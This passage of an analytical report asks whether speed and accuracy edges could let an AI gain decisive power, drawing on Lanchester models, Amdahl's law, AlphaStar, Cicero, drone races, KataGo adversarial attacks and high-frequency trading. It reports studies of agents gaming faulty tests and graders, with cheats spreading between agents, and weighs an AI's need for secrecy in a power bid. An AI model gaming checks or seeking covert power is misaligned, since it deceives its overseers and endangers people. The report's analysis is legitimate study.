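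Reasoning models could also handle much longer chains in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. According to the horizon formula, the fivefold gap between GPT-5 and Claude corresponds to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step. This is good evidence that execution alone can separate systems that follow the same plan, though the models are from 2025 and the task is artificial, with one correct sequence of steps and no opponent.

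The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that a system never corrects its errors. Because of the second assumption, it underestimates success on work that can be checked. A system with 99% accuracy that catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors is effectively 99.9% accurate.

The assumption of constant accuracy is harder to judge. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied it to METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take a human. If an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of that time, its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 80% horizon was only a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours is 80% reliable only on tasks of about 7 to 10 hours.

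Ord later concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the same pattern can arise when the risk within each task is constant, or even rising, as long as some tasks are riskier than others. Agents fail early on the risky tasks, so the tasks still running are increasingly the safer ones, and the average risk seems to fall. An agent's average accuracy may be a poor guide to how it will do on a particular operation.

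### Edges in a fight

In a battle, each side's losses also weaken its ability to cause further losses, so an early advantage tends to grow. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described this with a pair of equations during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains the version for aimed fire. Each side loses units at a rate equal to the number of enemy units times their effectiveness, meaning the number of opponents that one unit destroys in a given time. If red has *R* units with effectiveness *r*, and green has *G* units with effectiveness *g*, then

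d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

It follows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays the same throughout the battle, so the side whose term is larger at the start wins. A side's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why the result is called the "square law".

Suppose one force fires 20% faster than its opponent, hits 20% more often, does 20% more damage with each hit and keeps its weapons working 20% more of the time. Together, these advantages make each unit 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, times as effective. Because a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, this is equivalent to having √2.07, or about 1.44, times as many units. If both sides begin with 100 units, the better force destroys the other and has about 72 units left.

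The four gains multiply only because each improves a different part of the process. Firing faster helps little when a force is short of ammunition, for example, so a 20% gain in speed and a 20% gain in accuracy may then do no more than the gain in accuracy alone.

Under the square law, an AI that can copy itself gains more from numbers than from skill. Doubling the number of copies would quadruple its fighting strength, while doubling each copy's effectiveness would only double it. This holds only if all the copies fight together. A force that fights in *N* equal parts, one after another, has 1/*N* of the strength it would have together. MacKay gives the example of a red army with twice as many units as green, each a third as effective. Red wins if it fights all at once, but if green can fight red's two halves separately, green wins with nearly 60% of its force left.

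The same mistake would almost cancel the four 20% gains. If the better force lets its opponent fight its two halves one at a time, its strength falls from 2.07 times the opponent's to 1.04 times. If it fights in three parts, it loses. This is a serious problem for the claim that an AI could gain decisive power even with worse strategy, because a single bad deployment can undo several improvements in execution.

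When units fire at an area without aiming, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, so gains in effectiveness can offset a larger disadvantage in numbers. The four 20% gains would then make up for being outnumbered 2.07 to 1. Real battles don't follow either law closely. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites an excellent fit between the square law and the American losses at Iwo Jima in 1945, but two rival laws also fit that battle well, and the basic laws fail for the tank battle of Kursk in 1943. MacKay reports that the best-fitting exponents vary so widely between battles that the equations are of little use for predicting the next one. They are more useful for showing which advantages multiply and how easily a force can lose those advantages when it is divided.

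### When errors come together

All these calculations assume that results are independent of each other. Even slight dependence between them can stop small edges from adding up.

Suppose the 51% bettor's results have a correlation of 0.01, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Any two bets then have the same result about 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, a difference that is almost impossible to notice. But the bettor's chance of being ahead never passes about 58%, however many bets it makes.

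If bets have a correlation of ρ with one another, *n* of them average out luck only as well as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent bets. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, which is 100 when ρ is 0.01. At that correlation, luck matters about as much in 10,000 bets, or ten million, as it does in 100 independent ones. A faulty data source, a shared wrong assumption about the opponent, or anything else that affects many bets at once could produce such a correlation.

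AI systems are especially prone to this problem because copies of a model have the same weaknesses. Zhao reports an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's data on repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if their errors had been independent. When one copy of an agent fails a task, the rest will often fail too, so ten copies are much less useful than ten independent attempts would be.

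Agents can also pass errors to one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that just returned the answer the faulty test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

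Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Among the other 191, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the 191 that cheated reached 30%, or about 57 agents. If each agent had cheated independently at the 7% rate, about 13 would have cheated, and very rarely more than 25.

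A developer that tested agents one at a time would have badly underestimated this risk. But cheating doesn't always spread. Warnings from the honest agents kept it down to 12% in the networks, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates could be quite different in other kinds of work.

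Import AI (2026) describes a similar case at Google DeepMind in which nobody planted the cheat. A hundred agents were working together on 71 open mathematical problems and had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a way to trick the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared knowledge library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Sharing what they learned made the agents faster, but it also let a bad method spread quickly to all of them.

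### The slow part of the process

Speeding up most of a process can leave the whole nearly as slow as before. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. Speeding up 80% of a process a hundredfold makes the whole only 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8, times faster. Even infinite speed in that part would bring the total to just five. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) works through an example from chip design, where making a fifth of the work 20 times faster speeds up the whole by less than a quarter.

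The remaining slow part might be a factory, a delivery or a human approval step, which matters a good deal in cyber operations. This slow part greatly limits how many more bets a side can make by speeding up the rest. A side that used to make 100 bets a year and makes 80% of its process 100 times faster can now make about 480, not 10,000. If it has a 51% chance of winning each bet, its chance of finishing the year ahead rises from 54% to about 65%, far below the 98% it would have with 10,000 bets.

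Adding more agents runs into the same limit. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five agents on coding jobs with twenty parts each. When eighteen parts were independent, larger teams finished noticeably faster, though still more slowly than Amdahl's law would allow. When sixteen parts depended on one another, extra agents brought almost no improvement. The researchers had assigned the parts in advance, so the teams didn't even have to spend time dividing up the work.

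Some kinds of work can avoid this limit. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the part of a task that needs fresh human judgement sets the maximum speed, but that agents can still do more routine tasks in the same time. A company with a thousand agents may settle one difficult negotiation no faster, but it could conduct a thousand simple ones at once. The gains from acting in more places therefore add up more easily than the gains from acting faster in one place, provided that the places don't all need the same person's attention.

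### Errors that end the game

More actions also mean more chances of disaster. Suppose each bet the 51% bettor makes carries a one in 10,000 chance of ending the effort, perhaps because opponents discover what the bettor is doing and shut it down. Over 100 bets, it has a 99% chance of avoiding this. Over 10,000, that chance falls to 37%, and its chance of surviving and finishing ahead is about 36%. To have a 95% chance of surviving 10,000 bets, it would have to cut the risk to about one in 195,000 per bet.

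A fast side can therefore do worse than a slow one with the same error rate. A leaked plan or an accidental war may not be recoverable, as a trading loss usually is. Acting more often would be a particular problem for an AI that needed secrecy, since every additional action might reveal it.

Some contests also happen only once. If a side has a 51% chance of winning a single decisive vote, the speed at which it could repeat the vote doesn't matter. An execution advantage can still settle a one-off contest made up of many small engagements, such as a battle. But small edges can't add up when the outcome depends on a single choice, such as which ally to trust.

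### Conditions for stacking

Small edges are likely to grow into a large one when:

- the side can act many times and risks only a small part of what it has each time;
- its errors are nearly independent, so that its copies don't all fail together;
- it can correct a mistake before the mistake ends the whole effort;
- its speed covers almost the entire process, including approvals and physical work;
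- its separate edges improve different parts of the work, so that they multiply;
- it keeps its winnings for the next contest, and its opponents can't leave or adapt in time to remove the edge.

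## Did game-playing AI win by strategy or by execution?

Competitive games meet most of these conditions. A player makes many small choices, can usually recover from a mistake, and never has to wait for a delivery or a manager's approval. If a player with better execution can beat an opponent with an equally good strategy anywhere, it should happen in games. Games also leave complete records, so researchers can check how a program won, which is rarely possible after a war or a business failure.

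Execution decided some of the best-known wins, but only for programs that already played sensibly. Programs that were much faster but planned poorly lost to ordinary good players. In chess and Go, where physical speed gives no advantage, programs won by choosing better moves.

### AlphaStar's ten wins

StarCraft II is a real-time war game. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings, while seeing only what is near their own units. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units "micro". Macro is closer to strategy, although a game lasts only about ten minutes, so players soon learn whether their plan was good. Micro combines tactics and execution.

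In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat two StarCraft II professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. TLO was playing a race (one of the game's three sides) that he doesn't normally use, so the wins over MaNa are better evidence. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) credited the results to better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute in these matches, while MaNa averaged 390. DeepMind later added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

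Short bursts of speed matter more than average speed. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines recordings of the games against MaNa. In the second game, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions per minute over five seconds, and MaNa at 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where its actions moved units, picked targets and disabled enemies.

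Korzekwa then looked at 15 recorded matches between professionals. The players typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and none clearly exceeded 450. One won a match with a combat peak of only 215. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa, and it never misclicked. It could also see everything near its units at once, while MaNa had to move a camera around the map. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed. However, he found it surprisingly hard to separate useful actions from useless ones and didn't treat the question as settled.

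Speed also affected which plans were worth following. Irpan, a machine learning researcher, noticed that AlphaStar built many Stalkers, a basic unit that can jump short distances. Human players know that a stronger unit, the Immortal, eventually beats Stalkers. AlphaStar's opponent, MaNa, built Immortals, but in the fourth game the Stalkers wore down and destroyed them all. At times AlphaStar made hit-and-run attacks with three groups of Stalkers at once.

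The value of a plan depends on how well a side can carry it out, which makes it harder to say that two sides have "equal" strategy. An army of Stalkers was a good plan for AlphaStar but would have been a poor one for MaNa. AlphaStar also had good tactics. Irpan was impressed by its sense of when to advance and when to retreat, which clicking alone does not provide.

### What happened when AlphaStar had to slow down

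DeepMind then put tighter limits on the program. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) allowed it at most 22 actions in any five seconds and made it use the in-game camera. It played anonymously online against people who acted much faster than it did in their fastest bursts.

This slower AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server, with roughly 180 people ahead of it. Its ratings with the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835. TLO, who helped DeepMind set the limits, was rated about 6,336. So the program was very good without superhuman speed, but it no longer looked likely to beat professionals ten times in a row.

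The two versions differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the new limits. The later one trained for 44 days instead of 14 and had to learn three races instead of one. If anything, the longer training should have made it stronger, so the new limits probably weakened it.

Vinyals and colleagues also ran a proper experiment on speed, in a simplified setting with one map and one race. They trained separate versions of AlphaStar under different action limits and rated them against the same set of test opponents:

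| Action limit, relative to the standard one | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit on actions made almost no difference, and removing it made the program worse. This surprised Vinyals and colleagues, who suggest that a program allowed more actions uses its training to perfect unit control and learns a narrower range of strategies. The experiment suggests that a system which can win easily through execution may never learn to plan well. It doesn't show that speed would hurt a player who already had a good strategy, because each version learned the game under its own limit.

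In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) observed that OpenAI Five, a team of five AI players for the battle game Dota 2, similarly seemed to rely on its skill in small fights, perhaps at the expense of long-term planning. Its developers added a 200-millisecond delay to match human reactions, but it still excelled in fights because its players synchronized their attacks and did exactly the damage needed. Slowing a program's reactions therefore doesn't remove its whole execution advantage.

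### Fast programs with poor plans

Hobbyists and researchers had been writing StarCraft programs for about a decade before AlphaStar. The most successful programs could take tens of thousands of actions per minute or see the whole map at once. According to Vinyals and colleagues, none had beaten a professional, or even a strong casual player.

The older programs' losses are the clearest evidence in games against the claim that an AI could win with worse strategy. The programs were perhaps a hundred times faster than a human, but this didn't make up for their bad plans. They mostly followed hand-written rules and probably also chose their fights badly, so poor tactics must explain some of the losses. The losses also don't show whether speed would be enough if the gap in strategy were small.

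AlphaStar got much of its strategy from people. DeepMind first trained it to imitate the players in 971,000 recorded games, and imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. It then improved by playing against other versions of itself, with a training penalty for straying too far from human play. In a simplified setting, a version that learned without any human games reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the standard version. The game's weakest built-in opponent, "very easy", was rated 418.

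Both versions could act equally fast, so the huge gap between them came from what they had learned about how to play. The AlphaStar version that beat MaNa is therefore a fairly good model of an AI whose strategy is only as good as its opponent's. It had competent plans, many borrowed from humans, and carried them out better than any human could.

### Cicero and the game of alliances

Speed hardly matters in the board game Diplomacy, because everyone has the same time to negotiate and choose moves. Seven players control the European powers on the eve of the First World War, and each tries to capture territories called supply centres. They negotiate in private, then submit their moves. Cicero, a program Meta introduced in 2022, combined a language model for negotiating with a separate system for choosing moves.

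*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Cicero won through its moves or its conversation. The study began with 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary English, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games.

The starting country mattered much more than messaging. Starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the best kind of messaging, which was limited to moves, added 0.2 compared with sending random messages. The margin of error on the messaging effect ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true benefit could have been zero.

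The researchers then ran 24 games, each with two to four humans and copies of Cicero in the other places. Cicero won 20 of them, but it held 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 games if every place had had an equal chance. Comparing humans and Cicero in the same country is more informative. Playing as Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and humans with 1.0. As Italy, which needs careful coordination of armies and fleets, they were almost level at 4.1 and 3.9.

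Cicero did this without being very persuasive. When it tried to talk a human into a different move, it succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when humans tried this on each other. It also sent about twice as many messages per place as the humans did, apparently for little gain.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero relies on "strategy", by which they mean its choice of moves on the board. They also call this "tactics", and most of it counts as tactics in this report, because players see the results of their moves at the end of each turn and these games usually finished after 14 turns of movement. Winning over a neighbour for the whole game is closer to strategic reasoning, and humans were better at the persuasion this requires. Cicero is good evidence that superior tactics can win a game of alliances without superior diplomacy, but it provides almost no evidence about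 the effects of speed.

### Dogfights

In August 2020 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI pilots in simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then won all five fights against a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign "Banger".

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), by DeMay, White and colleagues, who helped run the contest, attributes the AI's wins to very accurate shooting. The AI scored quick kills as the two aircraft came together. Banger, the human pilot, drew out the last fight by turning violently to survive the first few passes, but he lost that one too. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commented on the broadcast, spoke of "superhuman aiming ability" (Breaking Defense, *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, 2020).

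The AI favoured firing while the two aircraft raced towards each other head-on. Scharre notes that pilots like Banger are banned from taking this shot in training because of the risk of collision. Nobody programmed the AI to take it. As with AlphaStar's Stalkers, precision let the AI succeed with a tactic that would have been a bad idea for a human. The simulation also helped, because a real pilot who misjudges the pass can die.

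Aiming accurately seems to have mattered more than reacting quickly. According to Heron engineer Ben Bell (Aviation Today, 2020), Heron's AI adjusted the controls about ten times a second, while most rival programs seemed to do so about fifty times. The lower rate made its flying smoother and helped it keep an opponent in its sights. In the final between AI pilots, Heron beat Lockheed Martin's program by 16 kills to 4, so it was clearly better than other machines with equally fast reflexes.

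The contest had almost no room for strategy. Each fight was one against one, began with neither aircraft at an advantage, and allowed only cannons. The AI also always knew the exact state of both aircraft, which never happens in combat. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme's manager described a future in which AI handles tasks like dogfighting while a human pilot concentrates on "higher-level strategy". The contest took place in a simulator, but Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted it, reports that AI software flew a real F-16 against a human-piloted one in September 2023.

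### Drone races

Drone racing comes closest to testing execution alone. All the pilots know the course, and the plan is to fly through the gates in order as fast as possible.

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against three human world champions. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone with one camera, a motion sensor and a small neural network that sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. It finished its semi-final, two laps through eleven gates, in 16.59 seconds. None of the three champions recorded a time under 19.7 seconds in the tournament.

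Reliability may have mattered as much as speed. The published results list no finishing time for the human in any of the drone's three races, and none for the drone in the final. Bahnam and colleagues had trained several versions of the network and found that the faster ones were less reliable. Their most reliable version succeeded in 88.4% of its 43 flights, and most of the failures were due to hardware or development problems. At that rate, a drone would get through all three rounds only about 69% of the time.

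A human pilot, Minchan Kim, won the next championship final in January 2026. He and a drone from the team TII Racing had won four races each when the drone clipped a gate in the ninth and failed to recover, according to DroneDJ (2026). *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes Kim as waiting for the drone to make a mistake. Racers must pass many gates in a row, so a faster racer can still lose if it is slightly less reliable at each gate.

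### Chess, where better moves decide

In chess, a computer's advantage over people has to come from choosing better moves rather than from better execution, because moving a piece takes no skill and each player has minutes to think.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, and scored each one using rules its engineers had worked out with the help of grandmasters. In the second game it passed up a chance to win pawns and instead made a quiet move that prevented Kasparov's counterattack. The move seemed so human to Kasparov that he suspected a grandmaster had intervened, which IBM denied.

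Deep Blue had no general concept of a long-term plan. It searched through moves and replies and compared their scores, fast enough that the best player in the world took the result for strategic understanding. Any system that can search deeply enough may therefore be able to produce some of what people call strategy. This supports the case for an AI that relies on speed, but the strategy of such an AI would be more than merely adequate.

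Search works this well in chess because the rules are exact. A program can look twelve moves ahead and know exactly where the pieces would be. A company in a price war has to guess how customers and rivals will behave.

The strength of AlphaZero, a later chess program from DeepMind, is harder to explain by speed. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, thousands of times fewer than Deep Blue, yet it was a far stronger player, mainly because it was better at judging which positions were promising. It learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Scharre describes it giving up pieces early in the game, for no immediate gain, to open lines of attack against the enemy king much later.

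AlphaZero is the best evidence from games that better long-range choices can win. In 2016, the related program AlphaGo also beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that it calculated a human would make one time in 10,000. This evidence is limited because a chess opponent can only make moves the rules allow. But it counts against the view that computers beat people only by being quicker and more careful.

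### How people beat strong programs

In January 2019, MaNa won a live game against a new version of AlphaStar that had to use a camera, after losing to an earlier version. He repeatedly sent a small force to harass AlphaStar's base and withdrew it when AlphaStar's army returned to defend. AlphaStar kept moving most of its army back and forth instead of leaving a few suitable units at home, which gave MaNa time to build an army that could beat it.

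Korzekwa suspects the main causes were the camera and a lack of training. This version had trained only as long as the ones that beat TLO, which had lost 94% of their training games against the ones that beat MaNa. But Korzekwa couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that every version had flaws like this and MaNa needed six games to find one.

The slower AlphaStar that played online also had strange habits, such as sometimes blocking itself into its own base with its buildings and sticking with tactics that weren't working. In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement (2019), MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Its opponents didn't know who they were playing, so its rating doesn't show how it would have done against people who could study it and play it repeatedly.

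KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it wasn't an especially good Go player.

Its main trick was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. Letting KataGo search for longer made the attack less successful but didn't stop it.

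Extra speed helped so little because KataGo kept making the same misjudgement, however many positions it looked at. Since copies of an AI share its flaws, a slower opponent with one good trick could beat every copy, at least until somebody fixed the flaw.

However, such tricks can take a lot of work to find. The attacking program learned by playing huge numbers of games against a fixed version of KataGo, and it could consult KataGo's own network as it chose its moves. A country or company would rarely have that kind of access to a hostile AI. MaNa's win is more relevant in this respect, since he had only a handful of games to learn from.

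### Defences against odd plans

Developers have had some success in closing these gaps. DeepMind trained AlphaStar against "exploiters", programs designed to find weaknesses in the main versions rather than to play well in general. In the simplified setting, adding exploiters raised the main program's rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Scharre describes how human poker professionals occasionally found situations that the program Libratus handled badly. Its developers ran new calculations each night and quickly improved its play in those situations.

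Weaknesses in Go programs have been harder to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences for KataGo-style programs: training on positions that contained the known trick, repeating many rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring of stones.

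The defences make an attack harder to find. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly each side can adapt. An AI that could repair itself overnight would leave its opponents little time to exploit a flaw they had found, but the results from Go suggest that repairing one example of a flaw may leave the underlying flaw in place.

### What games leave out

The rules of real contests rarely stay the same. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games online, but Scharre reports that its developers had to modify it by hand every time Dota 2's makers added new characters or changed the map. When the developers let an audience pick a weak set of characters for it, it kept using its usual tactics and played badly. AlphaStar played online on only four of the seven maps then in use, because the selection had changed after its training. Opponents in a war or a market can change the rules deliberately,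 for example by cutting a network connection or suspending trade.

Game designers also try to give both sides an equal start, which makes small edges in execution unusually valuable. When two armies are the same size, a few seconds of better control can decide the battle. Diplomacy's starting positions are less equal, and the country Cicero played affected its results far more than its messages did. An AI seeking decisive power in the real world might start with no territory, no legal standing and very little money.

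AlphaStar also practised in a way that has no counterpart outside games. Each version played for up to 200 years of game time in 14 days of training, and losing did no harm. A program can learn good strategy this way if someone can simulate the contest accurately. Nobody can simulate a financial crisis or a change of government well enough to practise it ten million times, so an AI would have to rely on what it could learn from history, smaller contests and a few attempts of its own.

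Finally, players in a game can't get outside help. MaNa couldn't ask other professionals to join him halfway through, or ask the company that runs StarCraft to disconnect AlphaStar. A government or company losing to an AI could try both. Winning a game also gives the winner no extra resources for the next one. After ten straight wins, AlphaStar started its eleventh game with the same few workers as MaNa, and lost.

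## What has speed earned in financial markets?

Trading firms, unlike StarCraft players, can put what they win into bigger trades or faster equipment. Markets also suit small advantages, because a firm can make thousands of small trades a day and computers handle almost every step. If speed and accuracy alone could bring someone great power, finance should be one of the first places we would see it.

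### How latency arbitrage works

High-frequency trading firms use computers to make very large numbers of trades, usually holding what they buy only briefly. One way they make money is latency arbitrage, trading at an out-of-date price before anyone can correct it.

A market maker is a firm that offers to both buy and sell a share and earns the gap between its two prices. Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, and a market maker on the second is offering to sell it at £10.00.

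1. The price on the first exchange jumps, and the share is now worth about £10.03.
2. The offer at £10.00 on the second exchange is out of date, so the market maker sends a message to cancel it.
3. Other firms see the same jump and send orders to buy at £10.00.
4. The second exchange's computer deals with messages one at a time, roughly in order of arrival. If a buy order gets there first, its sender pays 3p less per share than the shares are worth. Everyone else, including the market maker, is too late.

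The jump can also happen in a related asset. When contracts on an American share index rise in Chicago, the prices on offer for similar assets around the world are briefly too low.

A market maker usually loses these races even if it is as fast as everyone else. If ten equally fast firms see the jump, the market maker tries to cancel its offer while the other nine try to buy, so a buyer gets there first nine times out of ten. Market makers cover these losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so other investors pay for them.

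### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Latency arbitrage was long hard to measure because the usual market data leave out failed orders, which makes a race look like an ordinary trade. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) avoided this problem by using data that Britain's financial regulator required the London Stock Exchange to hand over. The data included every message between traders and the exchange's computers for the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages in total.

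The researchers counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. This limit averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

Shares in the hundred largest companies averaged 537 races per company each day, about one a minute. Chance can't explain this many races, because if messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have landed close enough together to look like a race.

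The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds. Light travels no more than three kilometres in that time. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races, random delays inside the exchange's system let a message that had arrived slightly later win.

For the average large company's shares, a day's races lasted 0.043 seconds in total but accounted for about 22% of the value traded. The average race was worth only about £2, and in around a fifth of races the winner had lost money a second later.

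Six firms won 82% of the races. One of the same six was also the first loser about 85% of the time, so speed got a firm into the race but didn't guarantee a win. Slower firms were hardly ever in contention. They were mostly on the other side of the winners' trades, supplying 58% of the out-of-date offers.

Aquilina and colleagues put the total at about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The worldwide figure is rough because they assumed that other exchanges resemble London. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and other assets where similar races take place.

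### Being faster than everyone else

The London study measures how much there is to gain from speed but gives little evidence about which firms benefit most from being faster. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) examined this directly, using trading records for 16 high-frequency firms in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. It measured a firm's speed by how soon the firm could send a new order after someone traded against one of its waiting orders.

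A firm's earnings depended much more on its rank in speed than on its absolute speed. After adjusting for differences in how the firms traded, the fastest firm earned about 51,000 kronor (roughly $6,500) a day from these shares, the next four about 26,000 each, and the rest about 11,000 each. Once Baron and colleagues accounted for rank, absolute speed made no clear difference.

This helps to explain why firms kept spending on speed. Between 2010 and 2014, the fastest reaction time in the Swedish data fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10, so a firm had to improve as quickly as its rivals just to keep its rank. New firms entered during these years, but they tended to be slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. The leading firms' share of revenue didn't fall.

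The fastest firms earned more in total because they got to more of the opportunities, though they did not earn clearly more per krona traded.

The fastest firms may simply have been better run in other ways. To check, Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to firms that kept their computers in its building. Firms that rose in the speed ranking afterwards increased their revenue more than firms that fell. But only seven firms changed rank, and the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

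### Execution without better judgement

Together, these studies are the cleanest evidence that an execution advantage can win without better judgement. In a latency race, every firm sees the same public information and has the same plan, to trade at the old price before it disappears. In the Swedish market, a firm with better judgement should have made more on each trade, but the fastest firms made about the same per trade as the others. AlphaStar is weaker evidence because its speed was hard to separate from its good tactics.

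The estimates of revenue per krona varied with the method, so they can't rule out a small difference in judgement. Only about half of the high-frequency firms in the Swedish data reacted anywhere near as fast as the technology allowed, and the others presumably used their computers for something else. The owners of the fastest firms had also made a sensible business decision to pay for speed, years before their machines won any races. This fits the claim that speed can win when strategy is equal better than the claim that it can win when strategy is worse.

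Most high-frequency trades are less certain to make money than trades in a latency race. Virtu, one of the best-known high-frequency firms, made money on around 51 to 52% of its trades, according to Doug Cifu, its chief executive at the time. Yet Virtu reported only one losing day out of 1,238. If each trade were an independent even-money bet with a 51.5% chance of winning, a firm would need about 11,000 trades a day to have losing days that rarely, and a high-frequency firm can easily make that many.

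Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, gave an even lower figure for his own company, saying that it was right 50.75% of the time and that "you can make billions that way". His figure is weaker evidence about speed, because Renaissance's edge came from prediction as well as from fast and reliable trading. The firm looked for patterns in prices that other investors had missed, and often held its positions for days.

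### Why the winners don't run the markets

Five billion dollars a year is a lot for a handful of firms but very little compared with the markets it comes from. In London, race profits came to about 42p for every £10,000 of shares traded.

Extra speed can't make the profit available in a race much bigger. The most a firm can make is the number of shares on offer multiplied by the error in their price, and a firm that already wins a race by 5 microseconds gains nothing by winning it by 50. If fast firms took much more, market makers would offer fewer shares or charge more for them, which would reduce the profit available.

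No single firm had local dominance either. The most successful firm in London won 21% of the races, and the next won 18%. Each firm competed against others with nearly the same equipment, and small random delays were enough to spread the wins among them.

The profits also don't bring much control over anything else. A firm that owns a company's shares for a few seconds has no real say in who runs the company. It can spend its profits on other things, but it then has to choose those things well, and trading speed doesn't help with that.

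### Taking away the prize

Latency arbitrage depends on the rule that exchanges process messages one at a time as they arrive. In 2015, Budish and fellow economists Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing this rule with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price.

This would remove the prize in two ways. A firm 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news came just before an auction closed, so that its order got in and theirs didn't. With auctions every tenth of a second, that would happen for about one piece of news in 10,000. The rest of the time, several firms would bid for the £10.00 shares in the same auction and push the price up towards £10.03, so the market maker would get most of the money that now goes to the fastest buyer.

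Aquilina and colleagues estimate that getting rid of latency arbitrage would cut the cost investors pay to trade immediately by 17%. The figure ranges from 7% to 42% under other definitions of a race.

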